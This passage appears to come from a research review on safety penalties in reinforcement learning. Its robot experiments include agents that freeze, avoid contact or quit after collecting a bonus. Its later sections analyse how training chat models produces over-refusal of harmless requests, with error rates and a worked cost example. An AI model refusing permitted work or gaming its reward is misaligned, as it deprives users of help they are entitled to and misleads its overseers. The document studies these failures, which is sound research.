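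Rewarding agents for being safer than the limit requires can have a similar effect. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) give agents a bonus for staying below the cost limit. They cap the bonus because, if it kept growing as the cost fell, it would be largest for a policy with no cost, and they warn that it could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. In tests on two running robots, a low cap led to higher returns but frequent violations, while raising the cap above 0.5 brought little extra safety.

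### A fifty-fold larger collision penalty

Large penalties don't always stop a robot from moving. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm had no sensor readings of the pillars, but they were in the same positions in every training episode, so it could learn a safe route from experience. Hao then tested the arm with thicker pillars to see whether its route left any safety margin.

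In the first row of the table, the arm receives a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The next two rows raise this penalty 25-fold and 50-fold. The last row keeps the original penalty and adds one for coming within 80 mm of a pillar. *Safe success* means reaching the target without a collision.

| Penalty | Average clearance | Safe success, original pillars | Safe success, thickest pillars | Runs with at least 50% safe success, thickest pillars |
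| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| 0.2, plus proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

The 25-fold increase had almost no effect on clearance. The 50-fold increase widened it on average, but only three of ten runs left more than 20 mm. The proximity penalty gives the arm an incentive to stay farther from the pillars, but a collision penalty is the same whether the arm misses by 1 mm or 50 mm, so it provides little incentive to keep more distance than the pillars' slight random movement requires.

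The arm didn't freeze at either of the higher penalties because a safe detour earns more reward than standing still. An arm that stands still loses 0.05 points per step, plus its distance from the target, and misses the bonus of 5 for arriving. A safe detour avoids both these losses and the collision penalty, so no collision penalty, however large, makes standing still the best policy. Hao didn't test penalties above 10 and notes that, during training, a very large one might still drown out the reward for reaching the target.

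The proximity penalty made paths about 19% longer. At the end of training, arms with the penalty reached the target in 93.5% of trials, compared with 99.0% for arms without it, and most of the failures with the penalty involved the farthest targets. Some of the added safety therefore came with worse performance on the task.

In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode at the first collision, and arms without the proximity penalty eventually collided every time. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. It fits the earlier arithmetic of ending episodes early, because an arm that loses points at every step can stop the losses by hitting a pillar. Reaching the target would have scored higher still, so the arm was caught in a learning trap, avoiding the task by causing the harm that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

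### Low return is not proof of standing still

The hopper that Wagner and colleagues trained with C-TRPO hardly hopped, and it probably fell over within a few steps rather than standing still. It earned 4.2 points, whereas standing upright would have earned about 1,000. The other possibility is that it lost points by hopping backwards. Falling would have ended the episode before the robot could break the speed limit. The hoppers trained with SB-TRPO and CPO did better, with returns of 860 and 880, but still earned less than a robot that balanced on the spot would have.

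The four-legged Ant is another example. With a fixed λ and a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues recorded an average return of −2,602 and a cost of only 0.5. The standard deviation of the return across runs was 6,697, so a few very bad runs may account for the average. An idle robot would be unlikely to lose thousands of points, but the rewards for these robots subtract points for motor effort, so the worst runs may have involved violent movement that got the robot nowhere. With the PID rule and the same limit, the average return was 3,332.

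Researchers sometimes describe behaviour in words. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that in the Push tasks, earlier methods either ran into obstacles or got stuck and couldn't finish. A robot stuck against a box may earn the same return as one that has learned to avoid penalties by staying still, even though they stopped moving for different reasons.

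A record without violations can be equally ambiguous. In the speed-limit test by Ma and colleagues, three algorithms had no violations after 100,000 training steps, even though one of them was ordinary PPO, which ignores the limit. The robots had not yet learned to run fast enough to break it. After a million steps, PPO had violated the limit in 378 episodes.

Ma and colleagues also report the score of an untrained policy, which few such papers do. In the racing task, a car that acted at random had a return of 3.9 and a cost of 159. A car trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO had zero cost but a return of −3.2, worse than acting at random. Their own method reached a return of 21.7 with a cost of 0.4, so careful driving was possible, though it slightly exceeded the cost limit of zero. The paper gives no score for a car that never leaves the start, which could differ from the score of a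 car that acts at random.

The main results of Spoor and colleagues, Wagner and colleagues, and Hazra and colleagues don't include a motionless robot as a baseline or report how far the trained robots moved. Their experiments can show that changing λ, d or the algorithm changed return and cost, but those two measures often can't show whether a robot stood still, drove away, fell over or kept trying and failing. A few minutes of simulation with the motors off would provide the baseline for most of these tasks, and the distance moved could be calculated from the positions the simulator already tracks.

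## Experiments with robot hands and arms

A robot hand that has to press, lift or turn something can't avoid touching it, whereas a robot car can drive around a hazard. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, Abuelsamen (2026) points out that a held object moves only through its contacts with the fingers, and that a finger can push but not pull. A penalty on contact therefore discourages the only way of doing the task. Early in training the robot's touches are clumsy, so it incurs many penalties before it earns its first reward.

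Huang and colleagues chose a penalty because simple limits on force don't solve this problem. They note that a cap on motor torque has to be high enough for the hardest moment of the task, such as hitting a nail, which lets the robot use that much force the whole time. A limit on total force requires the designer to know in advance how much force the task needs.

### A hand that learned not to touch

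Their robot was the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and moves them with tendons that wear out under rough use. They penalised *impact*, which here means the increase in force on a fingertip from one time step to the next. With the settings they used, an increase of m newtons incurs a penalty of

m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2))).

The penalty is almost zero for small increases in force and close to the size of the increase for large ones. It is 0.02 for an increase of 0.5 newtons (N), 1 for 2 N and almost 5 for 5 N. When any fingertip pressed the block with more than 5 N, the hand earned one point and the episode ended.

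The formula lets us calculate what different ways of pressing would score, ignoring discounting.

| How the force reaches 5 N | Total penalty | Reward minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One jump of 5 N | 4.99 | −3.99 |
| Two jumps of 2.5 N | 3.66 | −2.66 |
| Five steps of 1 N | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ten steps of 0.5 N | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| No contact | 0 | 0 |

Under this reward and penalty, increasing the force in equal steps is better than avoiding contact if each step adds less than about 1.3 N. The hand moves 20 times a second, so ten steps take only half a second. Avoiding contact is therefore not the best policy.

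In simulation, hands trained without the penalty quickly learned to press the block, but with sharp jumps in force. Hands trained with the penalty reliably learned to avoid all contact. A single bump of 3 N incurs a penalty of 2.6, more than twice the reward for success, and an untrained hand is much more likely to bump the block than to press it smoothly. The learning algorithm stored up to a million past steps, but this couldn't help a hand that had never pressed the block gently.

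This is a learning trap, though it also involves overestimated risk. The hand's training experience provided good evidence that its own clumsy contacts led to penalties but no evidence about careful contact, and the learned policy treated all contact as bad.

### A block that breaks

In a second task, the block broke if the impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the episode with a penalty of 0.5, and pressing it successfully earned 5 points. A hand that succeeded once in eleven attempts and broke the block the other ten times would score zero overall. Yet hands trained on this reward alone never learned the task. They broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it.

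Adding the impact penalty helped in this task. The breakage rule treats touches of 0.5 N and 2.9 N alike, so the hand gets no signal that it is nearing the breaking point. The impact penalty differs between the two, so the hand can learn which way to improve. The larger reward for success may also partly explain why the penalty was less of an obstacle. Success was worth five times as much as in the first task, so even two jumps of 2.5 N would have left a positive score.

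### Curiosity about the penalty

Huang and colleagues' remedy was an additional reward for surprise. They trained five small networks to predict the penalty that each action would bring, and rewarded the hand when the actual penalty differed from the prediction. A reward for surprise alone would have encouraged violent blows, as long as their effects were hard to predict. They therefore combined the two signals into

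a · surprise − (1 − a) · penalty,

where a is close to 1 for light contact and close to 0 for hard contact. A light touch thus earns a reward for surprise and incurs almost no penalty, while a hard blow incurs nearly the full penalty.

With this reward, the simulated hand learned to press the ordinary block gently, and as quickly as hands trained without any penalty. No other method worked well on both blocks. A more common kind of curiosity, which rewards surprise about the hand's movements and sensor readings in general, was much less effective. Hands trained that way explored unusual postures but seldom touched anything.

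The combined formula rewards the hand for learning about contact and removes most of the penalty for light touches. Huang and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so some of the benefit may come from the smaller penalty.

They repeated the experiment on a physical hand with a foam block, with three training runs per method. Each run lasted 25,000 steps, or about 21 minutes of movement. Hands trained with the impact penalty alone, or with general curiosity, again failed to learn the ordinary press. The hand trained with curiosity about the penalty learned it with low impacts and was the most consistent on the fragile block. These runs were too short to show that the other hands would never have learned, but the simulated runs were 20 times as long and had the same outcome.

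### A household robot that stopped after picking up

In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot with an arm to move objects in kitchens. It had to drive to an object, pick it up and carry it to another place within 200 steps, using a depth camera and the coordinates of its target. Robots trained without a penalty were good at this, but often pushed other things around on the way. In one example, a robot moving a pot shoved a coffee maker off the counter and across the kitchen.

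The researchers added up how far all other objects were from their starting positions and penalised every increase in that total with a weight of 15 per metre. A decrease reversed the penalty, so the robot could move a chair aside and return it without a net penalty. This method uses the starting-state baseline from the research on side effects.

The experiment compared five training methods, each with five runs of 45 million steps. The table shows average results in kitchens and with objects that were new to the robots.

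| Training | Success | Success without disturbing other objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty after 20 million steps | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, multiplier starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, multiplier starting at 15 | 0% | 0% |

Training with the penalty from the start made the robots worse at finishing the task without disturbing anything, which is the behavior the penalty was meant to encourage. Ni and colleagues also tried this setting with three additional prediction exercises meant to speed up learning. Of the 20 runs in total, 16 ended with a success rate below 10%. In those 16 runs, the robots still picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes but ended the episode about seven steps later. They had learned to collect the bonus for picking up the object and then quit before they could knock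 anything over.

The robots whose penalty was introduced later are strong evidence that quitting was not the best policy under a weight of 15. They trained for 25 million steps with the same reward and the same weight, and could have ended the episode at any moment. Quitting takes one action, and the training method keeps trying alternatives to the current policy, so if quitting had scored better than carrying the object, these robots would very probably have learned to quit. It is much harder for a robot that already quits to learn to carry the object, because it gets no benefit until it has carried it all the way across the kitchen without knocking much over.

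The five runs with the penalty from the start had a mean success rate of 18.0%, but the middle three averaged only 4.8%, so the best run must have succeeded in at least 70% of episodes. That run had the same reward, penalty and algorithm as the others and differed only in its random seed, so the penalty itself did not rule out useful work.

The failure also doesn't seem to come from poor knowledge of the danger. One of the additional exercises trained the robot to predict whether its next action would disturb something. When the penalty applied from the start, robots that did this exercise succeeded in 1.4% of episodes. The exercise did no harm when the penalty was introduced later, and those robots succeeded in 81.3% of episodes.

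A smaller penalty might have worked from the start. Ni and colleagues chose the weight of 15 by testing it on robots that had already learned the task, and didn't publish a similar search for untrained robots. Their results show that this weight trapped untrained robots, but not how small it would have to be to avoid this.

PPO-Lagrangian was at a further disadvantage because the researchers set the limit on total displacement to zero, so the multiplier could rise but never fall. It started at 15, so it could only make the penalty harsher than the fixed weight that had already trapped most of the robots.

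### Rewarding gentle contact

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to take small objects such as screws from a person's open palm. The arm can't avoid touching the hand in this task, so they rewarded gentle contact. The arm receives 50 − F safety points for a touch with a force of F newtons, and zero for no contact. A light touch therefore scores higher than staying away, and the arm loses safety points only when the force exceeds 50 N, which they treat as the limit of comfort. The arm also receives 500 points for reaching the object.

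They trained robots in simulation with different weights on the parts of this reward. Without the safety part, the force exceeded 50 N in 52% of attempts. A safety weight of 1 reduced this to 13% without making the robot slower. A weight of 2 made its movements too cautious, according to the researchers.

Even at a weight of 2, a touch would need a force of 300 N before its safety penalty cancelled the 500 points, so that caution didn't come from a reward that favoured avoiding the hand. The reward did favour some slowness, however. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay makes the large bonus worth about 1% less. By our calculation, an additional step is worth taking if it reduces the force by about 6 N at a weight of 1, or about 3 N at a weight of 2.

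Mulkana and colleagues solved the problem without lowering the safety weight. They added a penalty for jerky movement and a term that encouraged large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. The robot then completed the task faster than the other safe versions, and only 0.2% of attempts exceeded 50 N. This suggests that the earlier robot was cautious partly because it hadn't learned where it needed to be.

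The final version succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 33% for CPO and 56% for a Lagrangian method. The final version and the Lagrangian method exceeded the force limit equally rarely, while CPO exceeded it more often. The published measures don't show whether the failed attempts stopped short of the hand or missed the object, so inaction may not explain the low success rates.

In 360 handovers with 12 people, a physical arm never exerted more than 10 N. An additional safety controller limited its speed to about 0.8 metres per second, and the researchers acknowledge that this controller also suppressed small corrections near the target. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, only half ended within a centimetre of the goal, and participants in the handovers sometimes moved their hands to help the robot finish. The low forces are therefore good evidence that the robot was gentle,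 but weaker evidence that it could do the task on its own.

### A penalty with a free allowance

A penalty can also exempt small, harmless amounts of the behaviour it targets. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone with a hook to pick up objects by their handles and deliver them. Sudden changes in the drone's commands strain the hardware and make flight less stable, so they penalised the part of each change that exceeded a threshold (0.12 by default). A plain smoothness penalty would discourage every change, including those the drone needs to reach the handle.

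They compared the two penalties in simulation, on the part of the task in which the drone has to hook the object.

| Penalty weight | Plain penalty | Penalty above a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | Learned the task, unstable later in training | Learned the task |
| 0.2 | Failed | Learned the task |
| 2.0 | Failed | Learned the task |

With the plain penalty, the commands barely changed between steps, so the drone satisfied the smoothness requirement without doing the task.

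Whether this was a learning trap may depend on the penalty's weight. The drone earns up to 0.6 points per step when its hook is at the handle and 0.18 when the hook is a metre away, so closing that distance is worth 0.42 points per step. The drone's success with the threshold suggests that it can do this while changing each of its four commands by no more than 0.12 per step. If so, the plain penalty at a weight of 0.2 would be at most 0.05 points per step, far less than the gain, so the failure at this weight looks like a trap. At a weight of 2.0, the penalty could reach 0.48, and staying away might be the better policy, at least during the approach.

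The threshold would help in both cases, because it allows the necessary movements without a penalty. But it also gives the drone no incentive to fly more smoothly than the threshold requires. Jin and colleagues found that lowering the threshold made the commands smoother and had only a minor effect on the task reward.

### A small penalty that nearly halved collisions

Some robots become safer under a penalty with hardly any loss of performance. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a model to steer many different robots through simulated houses in search of an object. They compared versions trained with and without a collision penalty of 0.1, using 2,000 randomly generated robot bodies.

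| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| Collision rate | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.9% | 60.6% |

The difference in success is small enough to be chance, while the collision rate fell by nearly half.

This experiment differed in three ways from those in which robots froze or quit. A robot can look for an object without bumping into anything, so the penalty discouraged collisions without discouraging the search. The penalty was also small: each collision lost 0.1 points, while finding the object earned 10. For the robot hand, one hard blow lost as much as five successes earned. Finally, ending the episode early brought no reward, whereas Ni and colleagues' robots could collect a bonus for picking up the object and then quit.

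The RING model had also learned to navigate before training with the collision penalty began. Eftekhar and colleagues first trained it to imitate expert routes that kept away from obstacles, then used reinforcement learning. Collisions wasted time in that second stage, so even the version without a penalty had an incentive to avoid them.

The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. The evidence is strongest for existing skill, because Ni and colleagues changed only the timing of the penalty and kept its weight the same. But existing skill isn't always necessary. The arm in *ContactRL* learned from scratch to touch a person's hand, with a reward that made gentle contact clearly worthwhile.

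### Matching remedies to causes

The remedies in these experiments work against different causes of inaction.

| Remedy | Learning trap | True optimum | Overestimated risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay the penalty | Helps, because the robot learns the task first | No lasting effect, because the final scores are the same | Can help, because early practice provides evidence |
| Penalise only above a threshold | Can help, because early attempts lose less | Helps if the task needs only contact or movement below the threshold | Doesn't correct the estimate |
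| Reward curiosity about the penalty | Helps, because the robot keeps trying contact | No lasting effect once the bonus is gone | Helps, because the robot tests its predictions |

The experiments support the first column best. The other two columns are based mostly on how the remedies work, because none of these studies was designed to create a case where inaction was truly optimal, or where risk was overestimated, and then fix it.

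Delaying the penalty is simple, but it allows unrestricted damage in the first phase. This is acceptable in a simulated kitchen but not for a physical hand with fragile tendons. Rewarding curiosity about the penalty suits the physical hand better because the penalty discourages hard blows from the start.

The designer also has to decide when the delay should end. Ni and colleagues introduced the penalty after 20 million steps, and Jin and colleagues also used a fixed step in their full training. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead linked the penalty to the robot's skill. They trained a four-legged robot to walk and do tasks such as pressing a button by placing its feet on chosen spots. The penalty for wrong contacts started at zero and rose with the difficulty level, which went up when the robot completed at least ten stages of a plan and down when it completed fewer than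 five. A struggling robot therefore got a smaller penalty, whereas a Lagrangian method increases the penalty for any robot that causes too much harm, even a beginner. Atanassov and colleagues didn't test the robot with the full penalty from the start, so the benefit of this schedule is unproven.

A threshold alone may not stop a robot from learning to avoid contact. Huang and colleagues' formula already barely penalised light contact, and the hand still learned to avoid it. The reward probably explains why the drone and the hand behaved differently. The drone's reward increased with every centimetre it moved towards the handle, so it could improve gradually. The hand's reward was sparse, so light touches gave it no sign of progress.

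Designers can also limit which contacts are penalised or how large the penalty can get. *ConCent* (2026) rewards a robot for making the contacts that a human demonstration included, and penalises only collisions the task doesn't need. *PatternDex* (2026) penalises a pair of robot hands for touching an object far from the intended points, but caps this penalty at 3 so that it can't overwhelm the reward for touching the right ones. Both methods require the useful contacts to be known in advance. Once the penalty reaches its cap, the robot also has no further incentive to avoid wrong contacts.

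Many newer robots start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Such a model can already do many tasks before any safety training, much like the robots whose penalty was introduced late. *SafeVLA*, described in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), then trains the model to maximise reward within cost limits. But existing skill doesn't seem to remove the problem entirely. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), Lagrangian training often leaves these models either still violating the limits or too conservative. *ShieldVLA* instead estimates which situations are safe, and trains the model to pursue the task in those situations and return to safety when it is close to danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage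 points.

A reward function can also penalise inaction itself. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) trains a model that controls a robot by calling software tools. After a check showed that the task was unfinished, earlier versions of the model often kept requesting information without moving the robot until they ran out of calls. The new reward allows four such requests after each failed check and penalises any more, with the total penalty capped at half the reward for success. A successful episode therefore always scores higher than a failed one, however many requests the model made. Any movement ends the count, though, so even a useless one would stop the penalty.

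## Experiments in training chat models to refuse

Refusing a request takes less skill than answering it well, just as staying away from a block took the robot hand less skill than pressing it gently. A chat model's reward for refusing depends on how developers collect and combine people's judgements of its replies. Developers have changed the judgements, the rules for combining them and the training itself, but have not always measured how these changes affected replies to harmless requests.

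### The same reply to every sensitive question

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that many of their early models at Anthropic gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, if a user expressed any displeasure, the model recommended therapy and professional help.

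The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements held two kinds of conversation. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each step. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* one, to explore the model's weaknesses as fully as possible. Training then taught the model to avoid the kind of reply they had picked in the second kind of conversation.

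Bai and colleagues think this made refusal both easy to learn and hard to improve on. The model only has to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that", which is probably enough for a very good score. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, as what the researchers call a "hostage negotiator". But because the workers kept steering towards the worse reply, conversations rarely contained a sophisticated response after the first exchange, so the data showed the model what to avoid but rarely what to do instead.

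The scores fit this account. On provocative prompts, the trained model scored about as well as the best replies in the workers' comparisons, but on requests for help it scored no better than typical ones. The reward model could not guide it any further on harmlessness, though it still had plenty of room to become more helpful.

To fix this, Bai and colleagues included a larger share of requests for help during reinforcement learning. They say that this partly solved the problem, but that traces of the old behaviour remained in later models. They also wanted workers to pick the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. In early attempts, some workers made mistakes because they found it confusing to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time.

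Adding requests for help worked even though neither the reward for a reply nor the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty depends on how often other prompts come up in training. If recommending therapy had been the highest-scoring reply to a mild complaint, it would have stayed so however many requests the researchers added. The exaggerated replies were therefore probably, at least in part, a failure of learning, in which the model learned an easy reply first and used it too widely. How large that part was is unclear, because the researchers give no refusal rates from before and after the change.

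In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. This means that a reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons, which came from provocative conversations, tends to prefer the less helpful reply.

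Larger reward models lost less accuracy on helpfulness when the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness data from 1 to 10. Accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, a reward model can overestimate risk simply because it is small, even when the people who supplied the data judged every request correctly.

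### Separate scores for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constrained problem from robotics to chat models. Crowdworkers first labeled each reply as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model*, which gives harmful replies a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

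The workers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% of cases for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful, so a worker giving one verdict must decide how to weigh the two qualities, and workers weigh them differently.

The researchers wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and did three rounds of data collection and training. Human judges found harmful content in 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts and in 2.45% of the final model's.

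Helpfulness improved as well. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% of direct comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above made the models more harmless but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight can favour the same policy as the multiplier does. The multiplier's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between the values they tried.

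None of these results measures the over-refusal rate. The test prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and deliberate attacks on the model. The large gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the model had learned to refuse everything, but it might still have refused a tenth or a fifth of harmless questions.

### How refusing harmless requests can satisfy the limit

A limit on average cost does not determine which requests the model refuses. Suppose a model receives 80 harmless and 20 harmful requests, and that limit is zero. The following costs and rewards are invented.

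| Request | Cost of answering | Cost of refusing | Reward lost by refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | −0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | 4 | −2 | 10 |

If the model answers everything, the average cost is 0.4, which is over the limit. Refusing a harmful request lowers the total cost by 6 and loses 10 points of reward, or 1.67 points per unit of cost. Refusing a harmless one lowers it by 1.5 and loses 2 points, or 1.33 per unit. Refusing harmless requests therefore meets the limit with less lost reward. The best policy refuses about 27 of them and answers all 20 harmful requests, for an over-refusal rate of 33% and a harmful-compliance rate of 100%.

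This result depends on two features of the scores, both of which Safe RLHF allows. Its workers ranked replies by helpfulness without regard to safety, so detailed instructions for a crime can earn a high reward. They also ranked replies by harmlessness even when all of them were safe, so the cost model can learn to give a polite refusal a lower cost than a frank but harmless answer. The negative costs of the harmless replies then offset the positive costs of the harmful ones. In the robot benchmarks, costs can't fall below zero, so careful driving can't offset the cost of a collision.

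If refusing a harmful request lost only 5 points of reward, the best policy would refuse only harmful requests, but it would refuse about seven of the 20 and answer the other 13. A lower limit would force it to refuse more, and once it had refused all 20, it could lower the average further only by refusing harmless ones.

The multiplier λ is also the same for every request, so when harmful answers push the average over the limit, λ rises and makes refusing more attractive for all of them. In the example, refusing a harmless request becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1.33, even if that request did not contribute to the violation.

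Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the limit stricter. They add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost during training, then test the finished model on prompts held back from training. If they can't be confident that the true average is within the limit, the procedure returns no model. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged their model's replies more helpful than those of a Safe RLHF model in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

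The guarantee covers average cost, so it does not protect against over-refusal. A model that refused every prompt in the same words would probably have a low average cost with little variation, and could easily pass the test. It is also unclear what the limit means. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF used. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful replies.

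### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d).

They prove that the best policy under this score exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. As in the earlier theorems about robots, the penalty only has to exceed the most reward a violation could gain. In practice they chose a moderate λ by experiment. Because the limit still applies to the average, the best policy can refuse harmless requests for the same reasons as before.

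They also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to words instead of meaning. It rated as unsafe a reply telling a novelist that a character would need a lockpick or a locksmith. It also rated a refusal as unsafe, which the researchers attribute to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" in the refusal. They blame the use of comparisons in training. Five replies to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe reply below another can outweigh the labels that mark both as safe. Their own cost model learns from 2,500 replies that people labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings.

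They tested both chat models on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The table gives error rates calculated from the human judges' counts.

| Model | Over-refusal | Failure to refuse unsafe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 10.0% | 4.5% |

The new model's rate of failing to refuse was less than half the old model's. The difference in over-refusal was four prompts out of 250, which could easily be chance, but a difference that small does show that the improvement in safety didn't come from refusing more of everything.

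The test casts some doubt on the explanation. Pandit and colleagues gave the old cost model a score of 0.07 out of 1 for its judgements of the Safe RLHF model's replies, which suggests that it marked nearly everything as unsafe, including refusals. But Dai and colleagues had found that it classified about 86% of replies correctly on their own data. If the cost model were as poor as the later test suggests, a model trained with it would probably not have answered 88% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The two groups used different prompts and may also have used different cutoffs between safe and unsafe scores.

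The new labels could themselves cause over-refusal. The researchers marked a reply as unsafe if it contained anything that might assist malicious use, whatever the user's intention. The same reply could therefore be marked unsafe whether a chemistry teacher or a poisoner had asked the question. This labelling rule is a policy decision, and even a cost model that learned it perfectly would discourage some useful answers.

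### Making a refusal earn less

Some researchers have instead lowered the value of the refusal itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, scored harmlessness from −3 to 3. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, which judged the results, to give a bare refusal 0. A refusal with a little reasoning can earn 1, and only a detailed and convincing explanation earns 3. They labeled their data on a similar scale, which gave basic refusals 0 or 1.

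In one example, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. The original model refuses in a single sentence. The trained model explains why manipulation is unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people, and the judge rates this reply safer and more helpful than the refusal. The reply is close to the hostage-negotiator behavior that Bai and colleagues wanted.

The rule addresses poor refusals of harmful requests more directly than refusals of harmless ones. If a judge sees slight harm in a good answer to a harmless question and gives it −1, a bare refusal still scores higher on harmlessness. The rule may also encourage lectures, since a longer explanation earns more points. The published results report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, but these figures come from comparisons between replies and can't be converted into either error rate.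 The judge also applied the same rule the method was designed around, so a model that had only learned to refuse at greater length would have scored better.

Ji and colleagues also had to cap the Lagrange multiplier, λ, because ordinary updates could make the model collapse. During training, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while unsafe replies became rarer, then oscillated and fell to zero. Some models trained with a badly chosen fixed weight produced gibberish.

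OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) makes the value of a refusal depend on the request. Written rules specify which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly and which it should refuse sympathetically, such as those about self-harm. A language model then checks each reply against simple statements, such as that the reply contains an apology or judges the user. OpenAI adds a weighted sum of these checks to the ordinary helpfulness reward, with weights chosen so that the right kind of reply to each request scores highest. Refusing a harmless request therefore lowers the reward.

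OpenAI scored each model by the harmonic mean of the share of its replies that were not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that it didn't refuse. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, which requires both shares to be above 94%, and one trained on human safety judgements scored 91.7. The model trained on human judgements was slightly safer but refused many more harmless requests. OpenAI's explanation is that annotators without precise instructions can produce data that makes a model overly cautious.

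The rules still require a correct judgement of the request. Many questions about biology or computer security could come from a student or an attacker, and the text alone doesn't show which. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) therefore grades the reply instead of the request. A reply that breaks the safety policy gets a penalty, which is larger for more severe breaches. Safe replies get more reward the more helpful they are. If a student asks how a virus spreads between cells, a general explanation and a refusal may both be safe, but the explanation gets the higher reward. A refusal can also get some reward if it offers a useful alternative.

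OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5 and compared it with refusal training in controlled experiments. The new approach made the models substantially more helpful and also safer, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining safety failures were less severe. OpenAI reports these results mainly as average scores for safety and helpfulness, which can't be compared directly with the error rates of the rule-trained model. Partial answers also make the distinction between answering and refusing less clear, because an answer that leaves out the one detail a legitimate researcher needed helps them little more than a refusal would.

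### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that this reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made. They tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored harmful ideas in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that can't safely consider a dangerous interpretation will refuse ambiguous requests instead of working out what the user means.

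Kim and Kumar therefore rewarded a small model for *harmful* reasoning followed by a *safe* answer. On harmful prompts, the model earned up to 0.3 points for harmful reasoning and up to 1 point for a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it earned points for being helpful and for not refusing. Half of the training prompts were harmless, to stop the model from refusing everything.

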